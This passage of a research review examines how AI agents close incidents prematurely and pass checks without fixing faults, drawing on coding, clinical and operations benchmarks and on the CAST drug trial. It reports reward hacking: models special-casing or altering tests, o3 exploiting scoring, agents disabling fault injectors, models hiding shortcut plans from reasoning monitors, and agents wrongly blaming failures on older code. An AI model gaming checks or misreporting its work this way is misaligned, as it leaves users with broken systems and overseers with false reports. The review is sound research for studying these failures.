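However, the models had no way to investigate, and nothing in the summary pointed to the load balancer. The best answer was that the evidence was not enough to identify the cause, but the models named one in all but 16 of the 375 cases. So the study is better evidence that models answer without enough information than that they stop searching too soon.

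### Stopping when the tests pass

Coding agents can look for more information at any time by rereading the specification or running tests. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied when they stop looking. Ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the code after each stage, but the agents never learned the results and had to rely on their own tests.

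The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of the stages. The hidden tests of the new behaviour passed in 52.7% of these stages and in 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the new behaviour worked. After a failed stage, such a pass was misleading. In 713 stages that followed a failed one, the agents finished with their own tests passing, but the code passed the hidden tests in only 24.5% of them.

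One likely reason is that when an agent misreads a requirement, it writes both the code and the test to match its misreading. Wang and colleagues examined 60 cases in which an agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the behaviour the agent got wrong was stated in the specifications or followed from them, so the agent could have found the mistake by rereading them.

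In 321 of the 367 stages whose last test run failed, the agents said the failure was unrelated to their changes or older than them. Running the same test on the code from before the stage would have shown whether this was true, but the agents had done so in only 23 of the 321. Some of these explanations may have been right, since the hidden tests passed in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test.

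The agents also failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they failed at detection far more often than at repair. The undetected errors harmed later work. New behaviour passed its hidden tests in 70.2% of stages after a success and 22.6% after a failure.

This is premature closure by the descriptive definition, because the agents stopped while the specification still contained evidence against their code. But they were building features, and nobody had told them anything was wrong. An agent responding to an alert knows there is a fault to look for, but it can still make the same mistake at the end if it writes a test for its own theory of the failure and closes the ticket when the test passes.

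### Models that diagnose patients

Researchers can test language models on the kinds of medical cases they have long used to study physicians. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) controlled the misleading information that the tested model received. A language model played the patient in 1,273 cases from a medical licensing exam. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed in a particular wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever supported it, but still reported the contrary facts. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose among four answers.

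| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

The models' errors matched the patient's mistaken belief more often than chance would predict. Each question had three wrong answers, so by chance a third of the errors would have matched. For the six main models, which exclude o1-mini, the share was 47 to 81%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61% of all cases.

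This resembles the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, in which a distractor led students to a wrong diagnosis. But a patient who insists on a diagnosis also puts social pressure on the model. Chat models learn from human ratings, which often favour agreement, so a model may agree with a patient even when the evidence doesn't support the diagnosis. An engineer who writes "probably the database again" on a ticket might put the same kind of pressure on a troubleshooting agent, though an alert would not.

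All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones were affected far less. o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, lost only about two points.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to the work of a troubleshooting agent. The study gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, and the models had to request each piece of information separately. The cases ran over three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). The models obtained about 57% of it in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, and they often left genetic results that matter for treatment unread.

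The researchers also report that 212 of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last round. They call this anchoring, but the figure probably overstates it, because the required answer became more detailed with each round. In one case, models correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute leukaemia when new results arrived, but got only partial credit because they didn't name the exact subtype. The rate also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14.

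In the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, 91% of transcripts met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, and the annotation found an error in only 8.8%. Yet more than half of all diagnoses in the study were not fully correct. A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation may therefore miss that the agent never requested the decisive test.

Anchoring and premature closure are rarer when a model has all the information from the start. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British exam for physicians, three times in its fast mode and three times in its slower "Thinking" mode. The model got 46 of the 1,158 answers wrong, and two reviewers categorized each error.

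| Main error | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading or contradicting the question | 9 | 3 |
| Availability bias | 7 | 4 |
| Adding an unnecessary diagnosis, test or treatment | 4 | 2 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 2 |
| Flawed chain of reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Overlooking a key detail | 3 | 0 |
| Premature closure | 3 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 1 |
| Accepting the first adequate answer | 0 | 1 |

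All three cases of premature closure came from repeated attempts at the same question. In one Thinking mode error, the model found the correct mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial" and reasoned its way to another, which is almost the opposite of stopping too early. The reviewers agreed on the categories much more than the physicians in the study by Zwaan and colleagues did (0.78, against almost zero). But the reviewers had an easier task, because they compared each answer with the official solution and chose a single main error. Diyasena and colleagues also warn that a model's visible explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

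### Learned bias, missing knowledge or limited search

There are three main explanations for these patterns. The first is that models learn human biases from human text. Case reports and incident write-ups usually present the evidence after someone has gathered it, so they contain many confident conclusions and few decisions about what to check next. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that training on such text may make the problem worse. Because models learn from what physicians write, some resemblance is to be expected, though Braitsch and colleagues find it striking that models fail like novice physicians "despite sharing no developmental pathway with them". However, Riddell and colleagues found much less anchoring in the Qwen models than in Llama 3.2 and Command R+. All of these models learned from large amounts of human text, so later training or model design must matter too.

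Another possibility is that the models lack domain knowledge, as Norman argues many physicians do. Braitsch and colleagues reject this explanation for their own results because language models do very well on medical exams, and they instead blame a failure to seek information. But knowing which test to order is also medical knowledge, and exam questions that supply all the results barely measure it.

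If a model's errors came from missing knowledge, giving it reference texts should reduce them. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* (Shi and Tong, 2026) tested whether a textbook and a clinical guideline helped a version of Qwen3 that can read images to diagnose 42 bone tumours. When the instructions told the model it was a radiologist, its first choice was right in 12 cases without the texts and six with them. When they told it that it was a bone cancer surgeon, the texts made no significant difference. These results are only weak evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation. The images were smartphone photographs of a screen, and the model had to search English texts using questions written in Chinese, so it may often have retrieved the wrong passages.

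The last explanation is that models have trouble searching and keeping track of what they find. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, and models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long context. They also tend to do worse when they receive a task over many turns. In Riddell and colleagues' study, removing the alerts drawn from traces improved diagnoses by up to about seven points, apparently because there were so many of these alerts that they hid rarer signals. Llama 3.2 found the faulty component in 31% of cases on the easier system when it answered directly, but in only 5% when it had to plan its own investigation.

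Context seems to matter less for stronger agents. Coding tools condense the earlier parts of a session when it grows too long. Wang and colleagues found that condensing made a difference of only five or six points to success in later stages, while whether the previous stage had passed made a difference of almost 48 points. How the search is organised may matter more. *JustDiag!* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing computer failures that has to justify ruling out each competing cause. It reached a clean conclusion 62 times out of 66, slightly less often than the same system without this requirement. In one case it found real storage problems but left the diagnosis open and recommended a further check, because an overloaded application or an operating system conflict could still have explained the failure.

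Experiments that change one thing at a time could separate these explanations. Researchers could plant a fault, add a misleading alert (similar to the distractor Al Essa and colleagues added), and count what the agent reads afterwards.

| Change | If the cause is a learned bias | If it is missing knowledge | If it is limited context or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the misleading alert first instead of last | The agent reads less afterwards | Little change | Little change, unless early evidence drops out of the context |
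| Tell the agent which observation separates the causes | The agent may look but discount the result | Most errors disappear | Errors remain if the agent cannot find or retain the observation |
| Give a new session a short summary of all the evidence | Errors remain if the misleading alert comes first | Errors remain | Most errors disappear |

Researchers should also ask the model, in a separate session, which observation would distinguish the two causes. If it answers correctly but didn't try to make that observation during the incident, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the omission.

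Zuo and colleagues ran something like the test in the last row. When o1-mini read GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations with biased patients and chose the answer itself, accuracy rose from 25% to 63.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had therefore failed to use much of the evidence already in the conversations. But o1-mini has more medical knowledge and also defers less to patients, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo erred because it lacked knowledge or because it tended to agree with patients. To separate the two, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have to read the same conversations in a new session, with the patients' opinions removed.

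### Whether "bias" is the right word

In statistics, a bias is an error that tends in one direction, whether or not a mind makes it. By that standard, the models that Zuo and colleagues tested were biased, because their errors moved towards whatever the patient believed. The failures that Riddell and colleagues counted may also be biases, but nobody varied the evidence to see whether the errors changed with it. Clark and colleagues observed that agents in SREGym pursue the first plausible anomaly, which may be a bias too, but nobody tested it this way either.

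Researchers also use the names of particular biases loosely. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure as giving an answer when it would be safer to ask for more information, decline or refer the patient to a physician. The researchers removed the correct option from 250 exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose one of the remaining options 55 to 81% of the time. This is a serious failing, but the models did not end a search early, because they had no way to get more information. They failed to reject a set of options that were all wrong.

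The models' rankings also suggest that the term covers more than one weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions, answering 81% of those without a correct option, but did best on 191 requests written to provoke unsafe medical advice, answering 59% inappropriately. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions (55%) but answered 77% of the requests inappropriately. A single tendency to close early should have produced more similar rankings.

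Handler and colleagues also found that all five models were much more careful when a patient's question contained signs of danger. When important details were missing, the models answered inappropriately in 5 to 36% of urgent cases and 73 to 96% of cases that seemed harmless. If troubleshooting agents behave similarly, they will stop too early most often on minor alerts, which people are least likely to review.

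The term "premature closure" is useful for troubleshooting agents as long as we can confirm it from the record of the agent's run, for example by finding that the agent never read a log that would have ruled out its diagnosis. To call an error "anchoring", we need a record of contrary evidence that the agent saw and did not act on. Neither term explains why the agent made the error, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the agent lacked the information to tell a memory leak from a growing cache, it needs that information. An agent that had the information but lost the measurement among thousands of log lines needs shorter logs to work from.

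## Why a cleared alarm is weak evidence of a repair

An alert that reliably indicates a fault can become unreliable once someone acts on it, because some actions silence the alert without fixing the fault. Physicians ran into this problem in the 1980s with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats.

### Fewer irregular beats, more deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Survivors with frequent premature beats are more likely to die suddenly, so many physicians prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives.

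*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug could suppress each patient's premature beats, then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

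NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on a drug (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%) had died. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a third drug, tested in a follow-up trial, did suppress the premature beats, but the researchers ended that trial too because more patients died on the drug.

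The drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Karakasis and colleagues explain that in muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can travel in a loop and set off a dangerous rhythm. If so, the drugs removed a warning sign while increasing the danger. A physician who watched only the premature beats would have thought the treatment was working. Without a placebo group, physicians might have blamed even the deaths on the patients' heart disease.

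Karakasis and colleagues also warn against applying the result to everyone with heart disease. Most of the patients had had their heart attack within the previous month, and many still had a poor blood supply to the heart. Flecainide remains an established treatment for some other rhythm disorders. So whether reducing irregular beats makes a patient safer depends on the drug and the patient.

### When one measure can stand in for another

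A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Before CAST, physicians treated premature beats as a surrogate for death. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that correlation with the true outcome is not enough to make a measure a surrogate. Under Prentice's definition, a measure is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatments affect it is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome.

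To put this in symbols, let λ be the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive, S the record of the surrogate up to that time, and x the treatment. There are two main conditions:

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

The first condition means that if we know a patient's record on the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the risk of death. The second means that the record must tell us something about that risk. (Prentice adds a technical condition, which rules out treatments whose various effects on the surrogate exactly cancel out in the average risk.)

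The first condition is the demanding one because it requires any difference in deaths between treatments to show up in the surrogate. Under this condition, the death rate for a treatment is the average of λ(t | S) over the records of patients on that treatment, so two treatments that lead to the same mix of records must also lead to the same death rate. If fewer premature beats had meant a lower risk regardless of how a patient came to have fewer, the drug group in CAST would have had fewer deaths than the placebo group. It had more, so the condition failed.

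In the leaking service from the first section, raising the alert limit and fixing the leak produce the same quiet alert record, but the service still crashes if someone only raises the limit. Because the crash rate depends on the action even when the record is the same, the alert is not a valid way to compare these two actions.

Suppose instead that we compare two code changes, one that fixes the leak and one that only appears to, with the alert limit unchanged and no restarts scheduled. The alert fires at hour 26 in the service that still leaks and stays quiet in the other, so it distinguishes the repair from the failed attempt if someone waits 26 hours. An alert is a valid measure only for actions that affect it by changing the fault. Even then, it misses any new harm an action causes in other ways, such as the harm caused by the drugs in CAST.

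Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history could be a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but not when comparing preventive drugs. Likewise, whether an alert is reliable depends on which actions it is used to judge.

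Even raising an alert limit can be a repair, if the limit itself is the fault. For example, *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a set of test incidents for AI agents, includes one in which a cost alert gives false alarms because somebody set its limit too low.

Prentice's conditions are hard to confirm. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes them as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. To check the first condition, researchers need data on the true outcome under each treatment, and with those data they have less need for a surrogate. Engineers can test a surrogate more easily than physicians can, because they can rebuild a service, introduce a fault and see which actions clear the alert without stopping the crashes.

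### Silenced alarms and relieved pain

Alert suppression also happens in hospitals. Bedside monitors can give several hundred alarms per patient per day, and staff who hear so many respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch alarms off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about it in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). Between January 2009 and June 2012, the commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. Reporting was voluntary, so the true numbers were probably higher.

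The same warning cites estimates that 85 to 99% of alarms need no clinical response. If the figure on a ward is 95%, a nurse who silences every alarm without looking is right 19 times out of 20. The habit is easy to acquire and hard to correct because the nurse may silence many alarms before one matters. An agent that learned from the tickets of a team whose alerts also rarely need action might pick up the same habit.

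Treating a symptom doesn't have to wait until the cause is known. Surgeons used to think it did for severe abdominal pain, and withheld strong painkillers until they had examined the patient because they feared that relief would hide the signs of a condition such as appendicitis.

Trials did not support this. *Do Opiates Affect the Clinical Evaluation of Patients With Acute Abdominal Pain?* (Ranji, Goldman and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of randomised trials and found that opioids may change what a physician finds on examination, but management errors rose by only 0.3 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 4.7, so a small harm remains possible. A later review, *Analgesia in patients with acute abdominal pain* (Manterola, Vial and colleagues, 2011), also found no increase in wrong diagnoses or wrong treatment decisions.

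The surgeons were partly right, since painkillers can remove some of the evidence. But the physicians in the trials kept looking for the cause after the pain eased. They still had the patient's account of how the pain began, and they could order blood tests and scans. Apart from side effects, relieving a symptom does harm only when it ends the search for the cause or destroys irreplaceable evidence. Restarting the leaking service avoids both if the agent has saved a copy of the memory and leaves the ticket open.

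### A benchmark that checks only the alert

In ITBench, a test of AI agents, a mitigation counts as successful if the incident's alerts clear. The test includes 42 operations incidents that Jha and colleagues built in live Kubernetes systems, such as a cache that grows until memory runs out and a service that starts from the wrong software image. Each fault triggers alerts, such as one for a high error rate, and the agent's stated goal is to clear them. Jha and colleagues' own agent cleared the alerts in 11.4% of its runs with GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested.

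*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also called STRATUS, that did much better with the same model. Separate agents detect, diagnose and mitigate a failure, and an "undo" agent reverses actions that make things worse. The system solved nine of the 18 ITBench mitigation problems it was tested on. In eight of the nine, it restarted the failing pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) one after another until the alerts cleared.

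Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STRATUS, write that this loop clears the alert without fixing the defect. But in the original paper, Chen and colleagues explain that the planted faults did not survive a restart, because the program that planted them could not recognise the new pod. So the restart did remove the fault in the test system, though only because of how the benchmark had planted it. Chen and colleagues warn that restarts may not work in reality, especially when the cause is a wrong setting or defective hardware. The eight cases therefore show a weakness in the benchmark, and we can't use them to estimate how often agents leave real faults in place.

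Without retries, STRATUS solved only two of the 18 problems. On a second benchmark, AIOpsLab, retries raised its score from two of 13 problems to nine, and Chen and colleagues found that it had dealt with the root causes of those failures or the conditions that triggered them. So retrying is not a bad strategy in itself, but an agent that tries things until a check passes will stop at any change the check accepts, whether or not it fixes the cause.

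Suppose an agent stops when the alert clears, and each of its attempts has a 10% chance of repairing the fault, a 20% chance of only clearing the alert, and a 70% chance of doing neither.

| Attempts allowed | Check | Repaired | Closed with the fault still there | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert only | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 10 | Alert only | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | Rejects symptom fixes | 65% | 0% | 35% |

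With ten attempts and the weak check, the agent closes 97% of its tickets, but two thirds of the closed tickets still have an unrepaired fault. With a check that rejected symptom fixes, the agent would look worse because 35% of the tickets would stay open, but it would repair twice as many faults. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

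A similar problem affects how STRATUS decides whether an action has made things worse. It measures severity as a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The system built by Chen and colleagues keeps a set of actions if severity has not risen, and otherwise reverses them. They prove that severity, as other agents see it, never exceeds its starting value, assuming that every action can be reversed exactly. The proof is sound, but it concerns measured severity, which is a weighted sum of alerts, broken guarantees and unhealthy machines. With all weights equal to 1, a service with three alerts, one broken guarantee and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 5. Silencing the three alerts would lower it to 2, which counts as an improvement even though the guarantee is still broken and the machine is still unhealthy.

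STRATUS reduces this risk by also checking user requests and the health of components before it declares success. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every pod appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept looking and found the wrong file. After it had put in the right one, 120 test requests produced no errors. A check of pod health alone would have passed before the repair as well as after it. (A later section covers stronger oracles.)

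### Training that rewards a passing check

The same weakness matters more when the check is part of a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the check is often a set of tests, and an attempt that passes them is rewarded whether or not it repaired the bug. If two attempts in a hundred repair the bug and eight others pass the tests without repairing it, four fifths of the rewarded attempts train the model to take shortcuts.

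Benchmarks for operations agents may soon be used to train them. Clark and colleagues describe turning SREGym into a training environment as a clear next step. They report that in ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can find and disable the program that plants the faults. SREGym hides this program from the agent. If a company trained an agent on ITBench's check, restarting pods would earn full reward on eight of the 18 problems, and the agent would presumably learn to do that.

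AI companies have seen such effects in their own models. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes "special-casing", in which the model wrote code that returned the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests. It usually did this after several failed attempts at a proper solution, and Anthropic traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning that had rewarded it. Anthropic's report on the next generation, Claude 4, describes much less special-casing, so developers can reduce the problem when they look for it.

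Shortcuts are usually hard to count because someone has to read the code and decide whether a passing solution is genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. No correct solution can pass such tests, so every pass counts as a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of altered tasks based on real software projects.

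METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that how often a model exploits its scoring depends heavily on the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a larger and more varied set. METR suggests that the rate was higher in the first set because o3 could see the whole scoring program. The tasks also differed in other ways, so visibility may not explain all of the gap.

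These models are now old, but the behaviour persists. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, cite SWE-Marathon, a 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks in which agents bypassed the check in 10.2% of attempts. Incident-Arena consists of 20 incidents in realistic applications. To guard against shortcuts, its designers had other agents try to game each task before accepting it. Their checks also reject changes that improve the measurements at the users' expense, such as throwing away waiting work or turning off traffic. We can't tell from this evidence how often agents take shortcuts on ordinary incidents at work, where nobody has built the task to tempt them.

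### Mistake or shortcut

An agent that raises the memory limit of the leaking service may believe that traffic has grown and the old limit was too low. It may also have evidence of a leak and raise the limit because that is the quickest way to quiet the alert. The first is a mistaken diagnosis and the second is a knowing shortcut. (A shortcut is "knowing" here if the model can recognise, when asked, that the change doesn't do what the user wanted. This doesn't require any view about whether models have beliefs in the way people do.)

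The change itself rarely distinguishes the two agents, because both run the same command. An altered check, such as a test rewritten to accept the existing code, is more revealing, although an agent may honestly conclude that a test is wrong. In ImpossibleBench the tests were wrong, and a model could have taken them as the user's latest requirements. The instructions therefore matter, and Zhong and colleagues found that stricter instructions about what to do when the tests and the specification conflict greatly reduced the number of passes. Telling an agent not to cheat would help little if it simply can't find the fault.

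Researchers can also change what the agent knows. If they hide the check, an agent with a mistaken diagnosis should make the same change as before, since it was trying to repair the service. An agent that was trying to pass the check should do something else, since it can no longer see the check. If researchers instead show the agent a measurement that clearly points to a leak, the mistaken agent should fix the leak, while the agent trying to pass the check may still prefer the shortcut if the repair is difficult.

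Another option is to ask the agent. After o3 had exploited the scoring, METR asked it ten times whether its approach followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. That rules out a simple misunderstanding of the task. It is weaker evidence about what happened during the attempt, because the question itself may have prompted the model to look at its work differently. The reasoning a model writes as it works is more direct evidence, and some models have openly stated their plan to get around a test. But Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that when training penalises such statements, a model can learn to leave them out and still take the shortcut, so their absence doesn't rule out a shortcut.

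STRATUS's use of restarts doesn't fit well under either heading. Chen and colleagues report no sign that the model had information about how the benchmark planted its faults, though they write that STRATUS "exploits" the fact that the faults don't survive a restart, which sounds deliberate. Restarting a failing program is a common first response. STRATUS tried one action after another until the check showed that the alerts had cleared, and clearing them was also part of the benchmark's task.

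## Symptom fixes in code written by repair agents

The first automatic repair programs also tried one change after another until a check passed. GenProg, one of the best known, made random edits to a program, combined the edited versions and ran the tests on each result. In 2015 researchers re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar programs, RSRepair and AE, and found that most were wrong.

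*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) summarises the results of GenProg, RSRepair and AE on a set of 105 bugs and other changes. GenProg produced correct patches for two of them and plausible but wrong patches for 16. RSRepair produced two correct and eight wrong, and AE three correct and 24 wrong, so only 7 of the 55 apparent successes were real. Most of the plausible patches just deleted functionality. Deleting the code where a program crashes stops the crash, and the tests still pass if none of them checks what that code was for.

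The researchers then built Kali, a repair program that can only delete code. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), Kali produced at least as many correct patches as the three older programs. Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from the programming language PHP, whose developers fixed a bug by removing an entire `if` statement. Kali's patch had the same effect. To tell whether a deletion is a symptom fix, a reviewer therefore has to know what the deleted code did.

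### Wrong patches that passed on SWE-bench

Agents built on language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but researchers who recheck those patches still find wrong ones. Most of this work uses SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real bug report or request from an open-source Python project and has it edit the code. Patches are graded by running the test files that the project's developers changed when they resolved the same issue. OpenAI paid 93 software developers to filter out unfair tasks, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

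Estimates of the share of wrong patches range from about 8 to 20%, depending on the agents and on how researchers check the patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from an early GPT-4-based agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu checked the passing patches of three later agents. They ran all of each project's tests instead of only those in the changed files, and found that 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to compare each agent's patch with the developers' patch, and 29.6% of the agents' patches behaved differently. Many of these differences were harmless. The researchers examined 77 of the patches by hand, judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong, and estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

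In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Some of these wrong patches are clearly symptom fixes. Wang, Pradel and Liu describe one in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and tried to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2, SymPy raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." With evaluation off, its check for imaginary coordinates treated every number as having an imaginary part. SymPy's developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false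 error but also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

Other wrong patches have little to do with symptoms. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. Django's developers converted the password to text first, but 25 patches did not, so they would fail if a site's settings gave the password as a number. These patches missed a requirement, and there was no reported symptom to hide. The share of wrong patches is therefore not the same as the share of symptom fixes.

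Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a solution that works differently. The new tests in SWE-ABS could have the same problem, since the model that wrote them had seen the developers' patch. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that depended on that patch's details, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be correct.

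METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their open-source projects accept, to review 296 patches by agents from 2024 and 2025 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written patches. Some rejections were about style, but The Decoder, which reported on the study, notes that many concerned functional errors, where the agent had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer.

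### Expert labels on 305 security patches

Unlike the researchers above, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) counted symptom fixes separately in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. They used 178 vulnerabilities from 30 open-source C and C++ projects. Programs in these languages can read or write outside the memory they have reserved, which may crash them or give an attacker a way in. Each vulnerability came with an input that triggered a crash and a report of where in the code it happened.

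The researchers compared their own repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and two research systems, PatchAgent and LoopRepair. All four used GPT-5.2. Each patch had to pass three automatic checks. The first replayed the original input to see whether the program still crashed, and the second ran the developers' tests. The third used fuzzing, making many small random changes to the original input for 12 hours to look for variants that still caused a crash.

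| Tool | Failed the replay or the tests | Failed only on variants | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 |
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 |
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 |

(LoopRepair relies on a program analysis tool that gave usable output for only five of the 178 bugs.)

The oracles could not separate Codex from Kumushi, so the researchers recruited eight graduate students with experience in vulnerability research. For each bug, three of them reproduced the crash, worked out its root cause and then labelled each patch independently, without knowing which tool had written it. A root-cause fix had to repair the underlying defect, while a symptom fix prevented or reduced the crash without doing so. The researchers used the majority label for each patch.

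The raters classified 34 of Codex's 153 patches (22%) and 23 of Kumushi's 152 (15%) as symptom fixes. All of these patches had stopped the original crash, passed the developers' tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing. The difference between the two tools was not statistically significant.

A team that skips the fuzzing would probably accept more symptom fixes. Codex wrote 174 patches that passed the replay and the tests. Of these, 21 failed on variants and the raters labelled another 34 as symptom fixes, so up to 55 (32%) may have left the fault at least partly in place. For Kumushi, the figure is up to 46 of 175 (26%). These are upper limits because fuzzing sometimes finds a crash with a different cause.

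Two raters agreed on 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.57 and 0.62, far higher than the near-zero agreement among physicians in the experiment by Zwaan and colleagues. But two raters disagreed on about one in five Codex patches, and the share of symptom fixes was only slightly larger than that. The overall rate of symptom fixes may be about right, since individual ratings and majority votes give similar rates, but the label on any single patch is much less certain.

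Some bugs are harder to fix than others, so the raters also compared the two tools' patches for each of the 144 bugs that both had plausibly fixed. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and judged the two equal for 37. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0065).

However, this comparison covered more than whether a patch reached the cause. If both patches were root-cause fixes, the raters preferred the more precise one, and if both were symptom fixes, they preferred the one that covered more ways of triggering the bug. Codex had only 34 symptom fixes, so at most 34 of Kumushi's 68 wins can be cases where Kumushi repaired the cause and Codex did not. The other wins must come from pairs where both patches had the same label. The significant result is that raters preferred Kumushi's patches overall, and the evidence that Kumushi reaches the cause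 more often is weaker.

The comparison was also unequal because only Kumushi's instructions included guidelines on what makes a good fix. Kumushi also used almost five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Codex, at an average cost of $4.02 per bug against $0.86. Wang, Basque and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, although the blind labelling limits how much this could have influenced the ratings.

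### How Kumushi decides where to look

A crash report lists the functions that were active when the program crashed (the crash stack), but the fault is often elsewhere. Wang, Basque and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers had changed a function on the crash stack in only about 60% of cases. An agent that reads only these functions will often see where the bad value caused the crash but not where it came from.

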